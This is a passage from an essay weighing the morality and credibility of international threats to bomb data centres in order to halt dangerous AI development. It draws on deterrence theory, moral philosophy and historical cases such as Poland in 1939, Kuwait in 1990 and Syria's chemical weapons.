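Fair warning alone doesn't justify a threat of force either. Claire Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, discusses the legal scholar Larry Alexander's view that a threat is justified if it is meant to prevent a wrongful act and proper notice is given. On that view, a town could set up a machine gun to fire automatically at anyone who trespassed on the courthouse lawn, as long as it publicised the gun. Alexander accepts this result, but Finkelstein thinks such extreme results call for limits. The gun would also be predictable and avoidable, so those qualities alone don't make force just.

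American law on fleeing suspects similarly came to require more than a warning. The old common-law rule let police shoot any suspected felon who ignored a warning to stop. The Supreme Court later limited this to cases where officers have probable cause to believe that the suspect endangers others. A comparable rule for strikes on data centres would require evidence that the project was dangerous and that its operators had ignored a warning.

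Finkelstein also rejects shooting one suspect merely to discourage others from running. Quinn thought it wrong to punish an aggressor solely to deter others, though Otsuka (1996) disagrees in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*. If Finkelstein and Quinn are right, a coalition can't justify killing people at a data centre solely as a way to deter other governments from building one.

### The message to North Korea

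In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky imagines an ultimatum to North Korea that begins, "You are terrifying the United States and China", and gives the senders' motive as "terror for our lives and the lives of our children".

The threat is easier to believe if the senders mention their terror. Threats are often implausible because carrying them out would also harm whoever made them, as Daniel Ellsberg (1968) explains in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*. North Korea might reasonably doubt that anyone would attack a nuclear power over some computers. Its leaders would have less reason to doubt it if they understood that the senders expected to die otherwise.

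Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes defending one's homeland from going to war over another country. Nobody thought Churchill had to recalculate whether Britain should defend its own beaches, but going to war over Poland was a matter of "policy". Yudkowsky needs North Korea to believe that the coalition sees the data centre as an attack on the coalition's own homeland.

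However, admitting terror also shows North Korea what frightens its opponents. It could start another suspicious project, or pretend to, and seek another deal like the one in 1994, with aid in return for stopping. The coalition might still find such a bargain far better than a war, but other governments would see that North Korea had been rewarded.

Yudkowsky's best argument for plain warnings holds even if he is wrong about AI. In 2023 he pointed out that if a coalition wrongly believed a Russian site might kill everyone, and meant to bomb it, Russia would still need to know the coalition's intentions. A government can't avoid an attack it doesn't expect. The legal ban on threats makes such warnings harder to give.

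### What plain warnings did in 1939 and 1990

The documents give little support to "one historical view" that Yudkowsky cites, which is that Germany invaded Poland partly because Hitler read Britain's warnings himself and mistook diplomatic politeness for weakness. On 31 March 1939, Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, publicly promised to support Poland if Germany threatened its independence. On 22 August he wrote to Hitler that some people blamed the war of 1914 on Britain's failure to make its position clear, and that this time there would be "no such tragic misunderstanding". The British ambassador delivered the letter in person the next day.

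Historians such as Richard Overy and Ian Kershaw put more weight on Hitler's doubts about whether Britain and France would fight. Both countries had given way at Munich in 1938, and they had no quick way to help Poland, especially once Hitler had made a pact with Stalin. His foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, assured him that Britain would stay out. Hitler postponed the invasion when Britain signed a formal alliance with Poland on 25 August, but he attacked a week later. He misjudged the warning, as Yudkowsky says, but plainer wording probably wouldn't have changed his mind.

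Yudkowsky's other example is Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, and it fits his argument better. A week earlier, the American ambassador, April Glaspie, had told Saddam that Washington took no position on his border dispute with Kuwait. She said he should settle it peacefully but did not threaten war. Some historians think a clear threat might have stopped him.

Others doubt that Saddam misunderstood. Tariq Aziz, his foreign minister, later denied that Iraq had received mixed signals. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied captured Iraqi records, found that Saddam had long believed the United States was plotting against him. After the invasion, the UN Security Council gave him until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait, and about half a million American troops were waiting nearby. He kept his forces there despite this clear threat, and the coalition attacked.

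Silence can therefore be dangerous, but a clear warning can still fail if the other government doubts the threat or thinks giving in would be worse than a strike. North Korea's leaders might have both reasons to refuse.

### Leaving something to chance

Threatening a nuclear power is especially hard because carrying out the threat might also destroy the threatener. Schelling offers a solution in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An article on the History News Network illustrates the idea with two people held together at the edge of a cliff, where one wins a prize if the other gives in. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can dance closer to the edge, and the other may give in before they slip.

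Suppose a government rates the loss from letting a rogue project continue at 30 units and the loss from a nuclear war at 100. It wouldn't stop the project if doing so made war certain, but it would accept up to a 30% chance of war. A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centre similarly creates a risk of nuclear war, because the coalition controls its own bombs but not what happens afterwards. North Korea could use the same tactic, for instance by letting local commanders decide whether to launch its missiles.

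This can make a threat believable without anyone intending mass death, so it avoids part of Kavka's problem. But it works only if the danger is real, and governments that keep taking such risks may eventually be unlucky. Schelling was also explaining what persuades an opponent, not what a government is morally permitted to do. The dancers risk their own lives, while a coalition would also risk the lives of people who never agreed to the danger.

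### Bluffs and traps

A coalition might try to avoid the moral problem by bluffing. An owner who believed the bluff would close the site, and nobody would have intended to kill anyone. Kavka thinks bluffing is often promising, but less so for groups that decide collectively. Finkelstein adds that when making threats is a large public practice, people eventually learn whether the threats are sincere. Treaty members would have to plan missions together and reassure one another, and spies or journalists could discover that no one meant to act.

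A coalition could also honestly intend to strike on present evidence while remaining willing to reconsider. Schelling observes that some governments have made sincere threats and then changed their minds when the moment came. Such a threat is more honest than a bluff and safer than a promise to strike whatever happens, though it would frighten the target less.

Once a government has made a threat, it may feel forced to strike to protect its reputation. Farrell imagines the wrongdoer objecting that the threatener chose to put herself in that position. He answers that if decent people could never enforce their threats, nobody would believe them, and they would be more exposed to attack. He concludes that they may adopt a policy of making fair threats and enforcing them when necessary. This is a reasonable defence of imprisoning an attacker for longer, but a poor defence of risking a nuclear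 war, because most of the victims would have done nothing to damage anyone's credibility.

A government can also get a better result by not carrying out a threat. In 2012 President Obama warned Syria that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line". A year later, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama prepared to bomb Syria, then accepted a Russian-backed deal under which Syria gave up its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. Critics said the decision not to bomb hurt American credibility, and Syrian forces used chemical weapons again. But bombing probably would not have removed as much of the stockpile.

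Ellsberg lists an irrevocable commitment as one way to make a threat believable. This would be reckless for an AI coalition, because it could not call off the strike if an inspector discovered at the last moment that the suspicious building was harmless.

### Hidden projects, hypocrites and weak countries

Threats against visible data centres give governments a reason to hide them. A coalition could reduce this problem by directing the threat at owners who refuse inspection, so that an open site is safer than a secret one. Schelling explains in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that a threat needs a matching assurance. The other side has to know what to do and that complying will keep it safe. Israel's bombing of Iran in June 2025, just before a planned inspection, would make that assurance harder to believe. Even a trusted assurance wouldn't stop a determined government from dividing its chips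 among small hidden sites.

The assurance is weaker still if the state making the threat is building superintelligence itself. Farrell allows threats that prevent people from doing wrong, but not threats that prevent them from doing what they have a right to do. A government that claims the right to build superintelligence can hardly tell a rival that building it is wrong in itself. It could claim that the rival's project is more dangerous and announce its responses in stages, as MAIM's escalation ladder suggests. But a rival that complied would be at the mercy of the threatener's AI. The threat might still prevent a disaster, since the threatener's hypocrisy doesn't make the rival's project safe, but it would do so much more reliably if both governments stopped.

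Weak countries can also complain that a threat wrongs them even if it is never carried out. White (2015), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, imagines Green telling Brown to stay out of Malibu or he'll be sorry. Brown stays away, so Green never hurts him. Most people would still think Green had wronged him, unless she had some special justification. A small country that closes its data centre under threat similarly loses its freedom to decide.

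The danger to everyone else could justify threatening a strike, since a country has no right to endanger the whole world. But that would also justify threatening powerful countries, which are much better at resisting. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* notes that the West stayed out of Hungary in 1956 because the Soviet Union was strong and likely to fight, so intervening didn't seem worth the risk. A coalition can't make countries equally powerful, but it can accept the same inspections at its own sites and offer a country that complies access to supervised chips, so that the rule also burdens the coalition and gives the weaker country something in return.

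### What would make a threat more defensible

A fair threat would have a clear trigger, such as an owner refusing to let inspectors into a site above a published size. The owner would need a way to comply and enough notice to do so. The coalition would limit the threat to the chips and the equipment that runs them, and apply the same rule to its own members. The table compares two kinds of threat on these conditions.

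| Condition | Yudkowsky's message to North Korea | A threat from a state in the same race |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | Partly; an unmonitored data centre, but he gives no size | Often disputed |
| Way to comply | Yes, by closing the site | Yes, but the threatener's own project continues |
| Notice | Yes, but he gives no deadline | Perhaps; none for covert sabotage |
| Limited target | Yes, the data centre | Possible |
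| Equal application | Yes, if the United States and China obey the ban | No |

A threat that meets all five conditions can still fail. If a coalition made such a threat to 20 governments, and each independently had a 5% chance of defying it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 64%. On the same invented figures, striking a defiant government would carry a 5% risk of war, up from the 0.25% risk that came with announcing the policy.

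The coalition would have to reconsider the strike on the latest evidence. The owner might have copied the model, the staff might have stayed, or someone might have found a way to sabotage the chips without bombing them. A fair warning strengthens the case against the owner, but it doesn't make a strike more effective or a nuclear war less deadly. The coalition should therefore avoid promising to bomb on a particular day. It could instead promise not to strike before a certain date, which would give people time to leave without committing anyone to attack.
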